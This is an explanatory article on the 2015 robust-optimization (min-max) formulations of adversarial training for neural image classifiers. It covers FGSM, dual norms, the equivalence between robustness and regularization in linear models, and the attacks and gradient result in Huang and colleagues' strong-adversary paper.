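# The 2015 robust-optimization proposals for adversarial training, and why they did not change practice before the 2017 saddle-point paper

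## What problem were the 2015 papers trying to solve?

Adversarial training is a way to make neural networks harder to fool. During training, an algorithm changes each input slightly in a direction that increases the network's error, and the network learns from the changed input, either alongside the original or in its place. In November 2015, three groups of researchers wrote the method as a single optimization problem: find the network that performs best after every input has been given the worst small change allowed. Such problems belong to robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up when the data are uncertain.

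The three 2015 papers are *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, by Huang, Xu and colleagues; *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, by Lyu, Huang and Liang; and a paper on local stability by Shaham and colleagues. The field adopted their formula as its standard only after Aleksander Madry and four colleagues posted the saddle-point paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, in June 2017.

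### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a label y. For an image classifier, x is a list of pixel values. Each grey-scale image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values, and its label is one of the digits 0 to 9. The function also depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called its parameters, θ. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes a neural network as a chain of simpler functions, or layers, each of which applies a linear map and then a non-linear one.

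The last layer usually gives a probability for each class. A loss function L(θ, x, y) turns those probabilities into a penalty for the example. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A network that gives the correct digit a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 2% has a loss of about 3.9.

Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over N labelled examples:

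min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Backpropagation computes these slopes layer by layer with the chain rule. Training then moves each parameter slightly against its slope, and repeats this over many small batches of examples.

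Backpropagation can also continue past the first layer to the input. The result, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel grew brighter and the parameters stayed fixed. Attackers use this gradient, which ordinary training doesn't need. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe an attack as the reverse of training, because the attacker holds θ fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, whereas training changes θ to lower it.

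### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an image classifier mislabel an image by adding a change too faint for a person to see. They could find this change by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, which made it hard to blame the errors on the quirks of one training run.

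An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In an illustration from Mądry and colleagues, a photograph of a pig still looks like a pig after the change, but the network labels it an airliner.

Deliberate attacks on classifiers were not new. Serban and colleagues trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and co-workers got spam past linear filters by editing the text of the e-mails. An attack in that older literature could go as far as altering every character of a message. Szegedy and colleagues instead asked for the smallest change δ that alters the label:

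minimize ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)

They also fed the altered images back into training, and Lyu and colleagues credit them with showing that this can improve accuracy.

### Measuring a small change

The bars in ‖δ‖ stand for a norm, a function that gives the size of a list of numbers. Three norms recur in this literature:

- The max norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel.
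- The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The sum of absolute values, ‖δ‖₁, adds up the sizes of all the changes.

The perturbation set is the set of changes that an adversary may make to one input. It is usually a norm ball of radius ε, which contains every change δ whose norm is at most ε. A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. If every pixel of an MNIST image changes by 0.1, the change has a max norm of 0.1, a Euclidean norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of 78.4.

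Norms are also only a rough measure of what people notice. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, shows a max-norm change that is hard to see next to an absolute-sum change that is obvious. Slightly rotating or shifting an image, which a person would hardly mind, can move it far outside a small ball around the original in any of the three norms.

The adversary's best move is easy to find when the function under attack is linear. Suppose its slopes are g. A change δ then raises it by the inner product ⟨g, δ⟩, the sum of each slope times the change in its coordinate. The largest possible rise over a norm ball of radius ε is ε times the dual norm of g, which Huang and colleagues define as

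‖g‖∗ = max over ‖v‖ ≤ 1 of ⟨g, v⟩

Take three slopes, g = (2, −3, 6), and a radius of 0.1.

| Limit on the change | Best change δ | Rise ⟨g, δ⟩ | Dual norm of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm at most 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 |
| Euclidean norm at most 0.1 | (0.029, −0.043, 0.086) | 0.7 | √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7 |
| Sum of absolute values at most 0.1 | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.6 | largest size = 6 |

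Under the max norm, each coordinate has its own limit, and the adversary changes every coordinate by the full amount. Under the Euclidean norm, the best change points along g. Under the absolute sum, all coordinates share one limit, and the adversary uses all of it on the steepest coordinate, which is why attacks in this norm tend to alter few pixels. So the max norm and the absolute sum are duals of each other, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. In general, the dual of the norm with exponent p is the norm with exponent p∗, where 1/p + 1/p∗ = 1.

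### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise mostly because neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear that small changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the loss. For example, suppose all 784 entries of ∇ₓL for an MNIST image have size 0.05, and each pixel moves by 0.1 in its harmful direction. If the slopes hold, the loss rises by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, enough to take the probability of the right digit from 90% to below 2%. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the loss by only about 0.14, and is as likely to lower it as raise it, because the effects of the individual pixels mostly cancel. This fits the observation in the notes by Mądry and colleagues that random noise rarely causes a misclassification.

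The attack that follows from the argument takes two lines to derive:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ⟨∇ₓL, δ⟩

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ⟨∇ₓL, δ⟩ = ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, reached at δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The upper line linearizes the loss by replacing it near x with its first-order Taylor expansion. The lower line is the max-norm row of the table with ∇ₓL in place of g. The sign function turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0, so the attacker moves every pixel with a non-zero slope up or down by exactly ε. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is a one-step attack because it needs only one input gradient, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run a separate search for every image.

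That made it cheap enough to use inside training. Lyu and colleagues estimate that a simple implementation of gradient-based perturbation roughly doubles the training time. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixed loss, with half the weight on the clean input and half on the perturbed one:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

The perturbation changes as the parameters change, so training keeps generating new adversarial examples against the current network. Training with this loss lowered a network's test error on unaltered MNIST digits. Less than a year later, Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, proposed a variant that, as Huang and colleagues describe it, trains only on the perturbed inputs.

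### The missing objective

By the autumn of 2015, researchers had recipes that seemed to help but no statement of what the recipes were supposed to achieve. The mixed loss can be minimized, but it measures the network's error only on the original image and one altered copy, and the alteration comes from a linear approximation. A network can do well on both images while another change in the same ball, one that FGSM doesn't produce, still fools it. The linear argument also doesn't justify giving each term a weight of one half, or keeping the clean term at all.

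Huang and colleagues objected that no theoretical analysis showed that classifiers trained with Goodfellow's or Nøkland's method were in fact robust; "both methods are proposed heuristically." Lyu and colleagues wrote that FGSM training "appears to lack mathematical motivation". They also criticized an earlier alternative, which penalized the network's Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. That method seemed to give more robust models, but it usually reduced accuracy and slowed training.

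Ordinary training could not fill the gap. As Mądry and colleagues point out, average loss makes no allowance for an adversary, so a network that falls to one has not failed at the task its designers set. Good performance on typical inputs and good performance on the worst nearby inputs are different goals, and only the former appears in the formula. The remedy is to change the formula by putting the adversary inside it:

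**min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)**

The goal is to choose the parameters that minimize the average loss when an adversary who knows those parameters changes each training input, within the allowed ball, to maximize the loss on it. This is called the min-max or saddle-point problem. The inner maximization is the adversary's search with the network held fixed, and the outer minimization is the choice of parameters. The label yᵢ stays the same throughout, which assumes that no change within the ball alters what the image shows.

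The 2015 papers use different symbols. Huang and colleagues write r for the change and c for the radius, and they sum over the examples instead of averaging, which does not change the best parameters. Lyu and colleagues state the problem for a single input and use ε for the change itself, with σ as its limit. Goodfellow and colleagues had already discussed a problem of this form, mainly for logistic regression, a linear model whose inner maximization has an exact solution.

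In this objective, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change to a training example can produce. Huang and colleagues note that if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the sum of these maxima is the number of training examples that the adversary can get misclassified. This number covers only the training set, so robustness on new inputs still has to be tested.

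The older methods can also be described in terms of this objective. FGSM approximately solves the inner maximization in the max norm. Ordinary data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of its inputs, replaces the maximum with an average over random changes.

This problem is hard to solve because a neural network's loss is non-convex in both the change and the parameters. The loss surface can have many peaks and valleys, so finding one peak does not rule out a higher one elsewhere in the ball. Lyu and colleagues call the problem difficult in general for this reason and approximate it instead. FGSM works well only where the slope at x remains a good guide to the loss across the whole ball. Otherwise, the computed loss falls short of the true maximum, and the network trains against a weaker adversary than the one in the formula.

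### From December 2013 to June 2017

The main papers appeared over three and a half years.

- **21 December 2013:** Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper on adversarial examples. It was part of the 2014 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading venue for neural-network research.
- **December 2014:** Goodfellow and colleagues posted their paper with FGSM and the mixed loss. They published it at ICLR 2015.
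- **October 2015:** Nøkland posted the variant that trains on perturbed inputs alone.
- **10 November 2015:** Ruitong Huang submitted the first version of the strong-adversary paper, under the title *Learning With Adversary*. The sixth and last version followed on 16 January 2016.
- **14 to 17 November 2015:** The IEEE International Conference on Data Mining met in Atlantic City, with the gradient-regularization paper by Lyu and colleagues on its programme.
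- **November 2015:** Shaham and colleagues posted the local-stability paper.
- **19 June 2017:** The first version of the saddle-point paper went online. Madry and colleagues published it at ICLR 2018.

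## What did robust optimization already know about learning from perturbed data?

By November 2015, mathematicians had studied objectives that include an adversary for more than seventy years. For linear models, they could often solve the inner maximization exactly, and in some cases the adversary had the same effect as a penalty on large weights. But the best-known of these equivalences don't apply to the 2015 formula, because they hold for a different perturbation set.

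### Minimax decisions, from Wald to spam filters

In 1939 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a way to choose between statistical procedures when nobody knows which distribution produced the data. The statistician finds each procedure's largest expected loss across all the distributions that seem possible, then chooses the procedure for which that loss is smallest. In 1945 Wald connected this minimax rule to John von Neumann's theory of games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Wald's opponent picks a single distribution for the whole problem, rather than a separate change for every input as in adversarial training.

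Peter Huber applied the minimax rule to contaminated data in 1964. He supposed that a small fraction of the observations came from an arbitrary other distribution, and looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance. That estimator minimizes a loss that grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. *Adversarial ML* (Yu, 2019) presents this work as a forerunner of adversarial training.

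Robust optimization doesn't need the probabilities, only the set of values that the data might take, called the uncertainty set. Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski did much to build the field from the late 1990s and wrote a standard textbook on it in 2009. Much of the work is finding uncertainty sets for which the inner maximization has a formula. Replacing the maximization with that formula often gives a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one.

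Machine-learning researchers were also studying adversaries by 2004, when Dalvi and co-workers treated spam filtering as a game. They worked out the spammer's best way to edit a message and then the filter's best reply. In 2006 Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis trained linear classifiers against an adversary who can delete up to K features from each example. The worst deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. Their training problem has the same structure as the 2015 formula, except for the kind of change allowed.

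### Regression with an uncertain data matrix

Linear regression predicts a number y as ⟨w, x⟩, the weighted sum of the input's features. Let X be a matrix with one row per training example and one column per feature. Least squares picks the weights w that make ‖y − Xw‖₂ small, where y now lists all the targets. The robust version lets an adversary add a matrix Δ from an uncertainty set U to the data:

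min_w max over Δ in U of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂

El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret studied this problem in 1997 for a set that limits the Frobenius norm of Δ, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. If the limit is ρ, the worst case equals ‖y − Xw‖₂ + ρ‖w‖₂. Δ no longer appears in this expression, so the problem becomes least squares with a penalty on the length of w. Such a penalty is a form of regularization, which statisticians had long used to stop a model from fitting the noise in its training data.

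A different uncertainty set produces a different penalty. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, gave each column of X its own limit, so that the changes to feature j across all the examples have a Euclidean norm of at most cⱼ. The worst case is then

‖y − Xw‖₂ + Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|

With equal limits, this is the penalty of the lasso, a popular method that sets many weights to exactly zero. The proof uses the triangle inequality to show that the changes can't lengthen the vector of errors by more than Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|. The adversary reaches that bound by shifting every column parallel to the current errors, with signs chosen so that every shift lengthens the vector. The equivalence also gives a reason for the zeros, because Xu and colleagues show that, in essence, a feature keeps a non-zero weight only if it stays relevant under every allowed change.

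Both results use the length of the error vector, whereas the usual lasso uses the squared length. The two forms have the same solutions once the penalty coefficient is adjusted, but in the squared form the coefficient no longer equals the limit on the adversary. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) restates the lasso result together with its column-by-column set.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, proved that the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty whenever the size of Δ is measured in a way that matches both the loss and the penalty. They also showed that this equivalence does not hold in general, and worked out the conditions under which it does. Anyone replacing an adversary with a penalty therefore has to check the uncertainty set first.

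### Support vector machines and the shared budget

The result closest to adversarial training concerns the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier for labels +1 and −1. Its margin on an example x with label y is m = y(⟨w, x⟩ + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), is zero once the margin reaches 1. SVM training minimizes the sum of these losses plus a penalty on the norm of w.

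Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, which a journal published in 2009, proved that this penalty is equivalent to an adversary:

max over Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ + δᵢ⟩ + b), 0) = Σᵢ max(1 − mᵢ, 0) + c‖w‖∗

The equation holds under two conditions, and later summaries often omit one of them. The data must not be linearly separable, meaning that every choice of w and b misclassifies at least one training example. The adversary must also have a single budget c for the entire training set, so a larger change to one example leaves less for the others.

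The proof uses both conditions. A change of size s lowers an example's margin by at most s‖w‖∗, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. The total loss therefore rises by at most c‖w‖∗, no matter how the adversary divides the budget c among the examples. A misclassified example is already on the sloping part of the hinge, so the adversary can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on that example. If the data were separable, some classifiers would misclassify nothing, and c‖w‖∗ would only be an upper bound.

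The 2015 papers instead give each example its own ball. Xu and colleagues call such sets "box-type" and note that earlier work on robust classification had used them throughout. For w = (2, −1), the dual norm under a max-norm limit is 2 + 1 = 3. With a shared budget of 0.2, the adversary can therefore add at most 0.6 to the total loss, whatever the number of examples, but with a separate ball of radius 0.2 around each of 1,000 examples, it can add up to 600.

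Xu and colleagues consider box-type sets too pessimistic because they allow every example to undergo its worst change at once. The objection is fair if the changes represent noise in the training data, which is unlikely to affect every example in the worst way at once. It is weaker for an attacker who can alter any input once the classifier is in use. Changing one input does not limit how much this attacker can change another, so the separate balls of the 2015 formula describe the threat better.

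### A separate ball for each example

When each example has its own ball, the adversary can choose each perturbation independently. For a linear model, the worst perturbation shifts the prediction by ε‖w‖∗ in the direction that increases the loss. The table shows the result for four losses, where r is the size of the prediction error in regression and m is the margin in classification.

| Loss on one example | Worst case over a ball of radius ε |
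|---|---|
| Absolute error, r | r + ε‖w‖∗ |
| Squared error, r² | (r + ε‖w‖∗)² |
| Hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0) | max(1 − m + ε‖w‖∗, 0) |
| Logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)) | log(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖∗)) |

Only the absolute error yields an ordinary penalty, because every example adds the same ε‖w‖∗. For the other losses, the dual norm stays inside the loss, so how much a large weight increases the loss depends on how well the model already does on each example.

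Logistic regression is the most useful case, since it is a neural network with a single layer and the usual cross-entropy loss. Leaving out the constant b, the model gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), with m = y⟨w, x⟩. The derivation needs two facts. The smallest value of y⟨w, x + δ⟩ over the ball is m − ε‖w‖∗, by the definition of the dual norm. And the loss always rises as the margin falls, so the change that minimizes the margin also maximizes the loss. The training problem becomes

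min_w Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + ε‖w‖∗))

This is exact, and FGSM finds the true worst case in the max norm.

Take w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.2. Without an adversary, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1.

| Limit on the change | Worst input | Margin | Loss | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.313 | 73% |
| Max norm at most 0.2 | (0.8, 1.2) | 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 | 0.513 | 60% |
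| Euclidean norm at most 0.2 | (0.821, 1.089) | 1 − 0.2 × √5 = 0.553 | 0.454 | 63% |
| Sum of absolute values at most 0.2 | (0.8, 1) | 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.437 | 65% |

An ordinary penalty of ε‖w‖₁ would have added 0.6 to the loss here, but the max-norm adversary added only 0.2. For x = (3, 1), which the model classifies confidently and correctly with a margin of 5, the same adversary adds about 0.005. For x = (−1, 3), which the model misclassifies with a margin of −5, it adds almost the full 0.6. The worst-case loss therefore penalizes large weights mainly on examples that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong.

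Goodfellow and colleagues drew the same contrast for logistic regression. The adversarial training penalty can fade if the model becomes confident enough, whereas weight decay, an ordinary penalty on the weights, never does. In their experiments, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well for a deeper network on MNIST, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its own training data. On a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error from 1.6% to 99%.

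Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, returned to this 3-versus-7 task and disagreed about when the penalty fades. They noticed that the formula in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper omits a label, so the "penalty" raises the margin for one of the two classes. With the label restored, they argued, the penalty fades only when predictions are confident and correct, and a large ε prevents such predictions. They trained the linear model on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, and it was about 96% accurate on clean digits and 71% under FGSM. A model trained with weight decay was also 96% accurate on clean digits but only 41% under the attack.

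On those figures, adversarial training outperformed weight decay against the attack it was built for. Galloway and colleagues still preferred weight decay, because an attacker who set a small number of pixels to full brightness could reduce the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance, while the weight-decay model held up reasonably well. This doesn't contradict the formula, since changing a pixel from black to white takes an image far outside a max-norm ball of radius 0.25, but it does show that a guarantee for one perturbation set implies little about another.

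### The appendix to the strong-adversary paper

Huang and colleagues put their own analysis of logistic regression in an appendix because, they said, it was not closely related to the paper's main content. The analysis contains three results about the problem above, where c is the radius.

The training problem is convex. The worst-case margin, y⟨w, x⟩ − c‖w‖∗, is a linear function minus a norm, which makes it concave in w. The logistic loss is convex and decreasing, and such a function of a concave function is convex. The adversary therefore adds no false minima to logistic regression. (The appendix prints the loss with the wrong sign, but the argument holds for the correct one.)

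The regularizer that the adversary induces is not convex. Huang and colleagues define it as the extra loss on an example, the worst-case loss minus the ordinary loss. Their counterexample has one feature, x = 1, y = +1 and c = 0.5. For w ≥ 0, the extra loss is

R(w) = log(1 + e^(−0.5w)) − log(1 + e^(−w))

R starts at zero, rises to 0.188 near w = 1.76, then falls to 0.109 at w = 4 and 0.007 at w = 10. R is therefore not convex, because a convex function cannot rise and then fall. Ordinary penalties such as ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂² are convex and keep growing with the size of w. For negative weights, which misclassify the example, R also keeps growing, by about 0.5 for each further unit of w. The total objective is still convex because the ordinary loss curves upwards enough to offset the downward curve in R.

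When a linear model can separate the training data, ordinary logistic regression has no best w, because doubling a separating w always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues' third result is that the adversary removes this problem if the gap between the classes is less than 2c. The adversary can then push examples of opposite classes past each other, so for every direction of w at least one example has a negative worst-case margin. Scaling w up sends the loss on that example to infinity, while w = 0 has a finite loss, so the best weights must be finite. They are also unique under some further conditions on the norm and the data.

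For example, suppose two training inputs, x = 1 and x = 0.3, both have label +1, and again c = 0.5. Without the adversary, increasing w always lowers the loss. With the adversary, the worst-case margins are 0.5w and −0.2w for positive w. Increasing w now lowers the loss on the first input but raises it on the second, and the total loss is lowest at about w = 2.26.

If the gap is wider than 2c, the data remain separable after the attack and the weights can still grow without limit. Huang and colleagues therefore describe learning with an adversary as a weaker form of regularization than adding a penalty. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, showed that in this case, under the max norm, the weights grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps. Their direction approaches the one that leaves the largest Euclidean margin after the worst attack,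 which generally differs from the direction that ordinary training finds. Their proof covers gradient descent with any constant step size, whereas earlier proofs needed extremely small steps.

Training can nonetheless be slow. On any fixed data set of this kind, the worst-case loss eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps. But Feng and Paudice also showed that for any perturbation radius and any number of steps, there is a separable data set on which the loss is still a fixed distance from its minimum after that many steps. Large step sizes speed up ordinary logistic regression, but this benefit can vanish when an adversary perturbs the data. Training can therefore be harder with an adversary than without one, even in the simplest case, where the min-max problem is convex and the inner maximum is exact.

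### Later theory of linear and kernel models

Linear models attracted new interest after 2017 because they let theorists study adversarial training without the uncertainty of an approximate attack. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, analysed the squared-error row of the table above. Multiplying it out gives

(r + ε‖w‖∗)² = r² + 2εr‖w‖∗ + ε²‖w‖∗²

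The last term is an ordinary penalty, but the middle term shrinks as the error shrinks. Under a max-norm attack, the dual norm is ‖w‖₁, and the results can closely resemble those of the lasso. On data from 442 diabetes patients, adversarial training and the lasso found almost the same weights over a range of settings. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training can match the lasso or, when the perturbation's Euclidean norm is limited instead, ridge regression, which penalizes ‖w‖₂². Their proof requires fewer weights than examples, a suitable perturbation radius, and inputs distributed symmetrically around zero.

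With more weights than examples, many models fit the training data perfectly. For every radius up to a threshold that depends on the data, adversarial training returns the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm, so changing the radius within that range has no effect. A large enough radius drives all the weights to zero. Between these limits, adversarial training has a practical advantage over the lasso under max-norm attacks, because theory gives a good radius without requiring knowledge of how noisy the targets are. Choosing the lasso's penalty coefficient requires that knowledge.

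Using this in practice requires a fast solver. General-purpose convex software is slow on large problems, and FGSM with gradient descent converges slowly even though each attack is exact. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024), Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues designed faster methods and tested one on whole-genome data from 504 lines of wheat. It finished in under five minutes, while a standard convex solver had not finished after a day. With its default radius, adversarial training explained 35% of the variation in the predicted trait, against 38% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the same kind of linear problem as part of a method for data compression.

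Kernel methods extend these results to curved functions. They map each input x to a long, possibly infinite, list of features φ(x) and fit a linear model f to that list. An attack on x is then hard to optimize because φ is non-linear. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the adversary change φ(x) directly. This restores the exact formula, with the norm of f replacing ‖w‖∗, and gives an upper bound on the damage from any change to x that moves φ(x) by no more than the radius. Xu and colleagues had made a similar connection for kernel SVMs in 2008. In a deep network, the features themselves change during training, and the 2015 papers had to approximate. One of their approximations is a gradient penalty, which applies the dual norm to the input gradient.

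Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, derived exact error rates for linear classifiers on Gaussian data when the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. In their model, defending some directions of the input lowers accuracy on clean data, but others can be defended without lowering it. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) describes how training progresses under Euclidean attacks when each update uses one example.

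The exact formula can also succeed where alternating between attack and defence fails. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a linear classifier that refits completely after each attack. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and the adversary may shift it by 0.25. The attack moves the positive average to −0.15, so the refitted classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then moves the positive average to 0.35 instead, and the weight turns positive again. With enough such features and a strong enough penalty on the weights, the process never converges.

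Putting the closed-form worst case into the objective avoids the cycle, and the classifier learns to ignore those features. Neural network training usually takes one small step after each attack instead of refitting completely, so the cycle doesn't carry over directly. But the worst case for a neural network has no closed form to put into the objective.

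## What did "Learning with a Strong Adversary" propose, and what did it find?

"Learning with a Strong Adversary," by Huang and colleagues at the University of Alberta, proposed training a deep network against the worst change to each input. To approximate that change quickly, they linearized the network. The worst change depends on the network's parameters, but they proved that, under some assumptions, the ordinary parameter update is still correct if it is computed on the perturbed input.

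The first version of the paper, *Learning With Adversary*, carries the header "Under review as a conference paper at ICLR 2016". It was clearly unfinished, as the section for experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, contains only the words "STAY TUNED!!!" Later versions added those results, an appendix on logistic regression and the word "strong" in the title. The paper is not in ICLR's *Accepted Papers (Conference Track)* list for 2016, though the list includes a paper on a related method, virtual adversarial training, by Takeru Miyato and co-workers.

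### The training loop

The objective is the min-max problem with a separate ball of radius c around each training input, and c is a setting that the user has to tune. Training repeats five steps:

1. Take a small batch of labelled examples.
2. Run each image forward through the current network, then backward to the pixels, to get the slopes of the output with respect to the input.
3. Use the slopes to compute a harmful direction, and rescale it to length c.
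4. Add the result to the image and keep the label.
5. Update the parameters by ordinary backpropagation on the perturbed images alone.

The clean images never enter the loss, whereas they carry half the weight in the mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues. They can be left out because an unchanged image lies inside its own ball, so its loss can't exceed the worst-case loss, and a network with a low worst-case loss must also do well on clean images. This argument requires the true maximum, though, because an approximate attack can overshoot a peak and land on a point with a lower loss than the original image.

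Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their loop resembles Nøkland's, which also trains only on perturbed inputs, but said the two methods came from different understandings of the problem.

### An attack on the class probabilities

Step 3 needs a harmful direction, and the paper offers two ways to find one. The stronger attack looks for the shortest change that makes the network wrong. Write αⱼ for the probability that the network gives to class j, y for the correct class, and Tⱼ for the gradient of αⱼ with respect to the input. Linearizing each probability gives

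αⱼ(x + r) ≈ αⱼ + ⟨Tⱼ, r⟩

A wrong class j draws level with the correct class, or passes it, when

⟨Tⱼ − T_y, r⟩ ≥ α_y − αⱼ

The right side is the lead that class j has to make up. By the definition of the dual norm, the left side is at most ‖Tⱼ − T_y‖∗ times ‖r‖, so the shortest change that closes the gap has length

‖rⱼ‖ = (α_y − αⱼ) / ‖Tⱼ − T_y‖∗

The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its solution for the Euclidean norm is correct. The change points along Tⱼ − T_y under the Euclidean norm and along sign(Tⱼ − T_y) under the max norm.

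The attack computes this length for every wrong class and uses the shortest change. Bringing class j level with the correct class doesn't guarantee that the network will answer j, because another class may have risen further. Huang and colleagues showed that this doesn't matter if the attacker will accept any error. Any change that makes the linearized network wrong must bring at least one wrong class level with the correct one, so it can't be shorter than the smallest computed length.

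Here is a made-up case with two pixels and three classes. For each pixel, the slopes of the three class probabilities add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

| Class | Probability | Slope, pixel 1 | Slope, pixel 2 | Shortest Euclidean change to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.6 | −2 | −1 | |
| 2 | 0.3 | −2 | 2 | 0.3 / 3 = 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4 | −1 | 0.5 / 6 = 0.083 |

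The attack targets class 3, even though the network gives it the lowest probability, because that probability quickly catches up with class 1's as pixel 1 gets brighter. The best change adds 0.083 to pixel 1 and leaves pixel 2 unchanged. Classes 1 and 3 then both have a probability of 0.433.

### The cheaper attack used in training

The other attack ignores the wrong classes and pushes down the probability of the correct one as fast as possible. Its direction is −T_y, which for the cross-entropy loss is also the direction of the input gradient ∇ₓL. Over a Euclidean ball of radius c, the change is −cT_y/‖T_y‖₂. Over a max-norm ball it is −c · sign(T_y), which Huang and colleagues identify as the fast gradient sign method. (Their printed formulas omit the minus signs.)

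In the example, this loss-gradient attack moves along (2, 1) and needs a length of 0.093 to produce a tie, about 12% more than the class-probability attack. The extra length comes from brightening pixel 2, which lowers the probabilities of classes 1 and 3 at the same rate and so doesn't narrow the gap between them. The sign version changes both pixels equally and needs a Euclidean length of 0.118. With only two classes, the class-probability and loss-gradient attacks would point in the same direction, because any probability one class loses goes to the other.

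Huang and colleagues found the same order on real digits. They trained a LeNet, a small convolutional network, to 99.1% accuracy on held-out MNIST images, then attacked it with changes of Euclidean length 0 to 4. The class-probability attack did slightly more damage than the loss-gradient attack throughout, and both did much more than the sign attack. Part of that large gap comes from measuring the changes by Euclidean length. The sign attack is designed for a max-norm limit, and every small change it spreads across the image adds to the Euclidean length. If it changes all 784 pixels, a Euclidean length of 1.5 allows only 0.054 per pixel.

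The class-probability attack is slightly stronger than the loss-gradient attack, but with K classes it takes about K times as much computation, because it needs the gradient of every class probability instead of the gradient of a single number. For ten classes, that means ten backward passes per image in every round of training. Huang and colleagues therefore trained with the loss-gradient attack, the weaker of their two Euclidean attacks, and kept the class-probability attack for testing.

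### The gradient of a maximum

Step 5 of the loop treats the perturbation as a constant. Yet any update to the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst, and one might expect the gradient of the worst-case loss to need an extra term for that movement. Proposition 3 of the strong-adversary paper removes this worry. Let f(r, θ) be the loss under the change r, and let L(θ) be its maximum over all allowed changes. If L is Lipschitz, which means that it never changes faster than some fixed rate, then for almost every θ₀

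∇L(θ₀) = ∇_θ f(r∗, θ₀), where r∗ is the worst change at θ₀

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient taken at the worst input. If r∗ stays fixed while θ varies, the loss f(r∗, θ) never exceeds L(θ), because r∗ is only one of the changes over which L takes the maximum. The two are equal at θ₀, and smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope where they touch, so f(r∗, θ) and L(θ) have the same gradient at θ₀.

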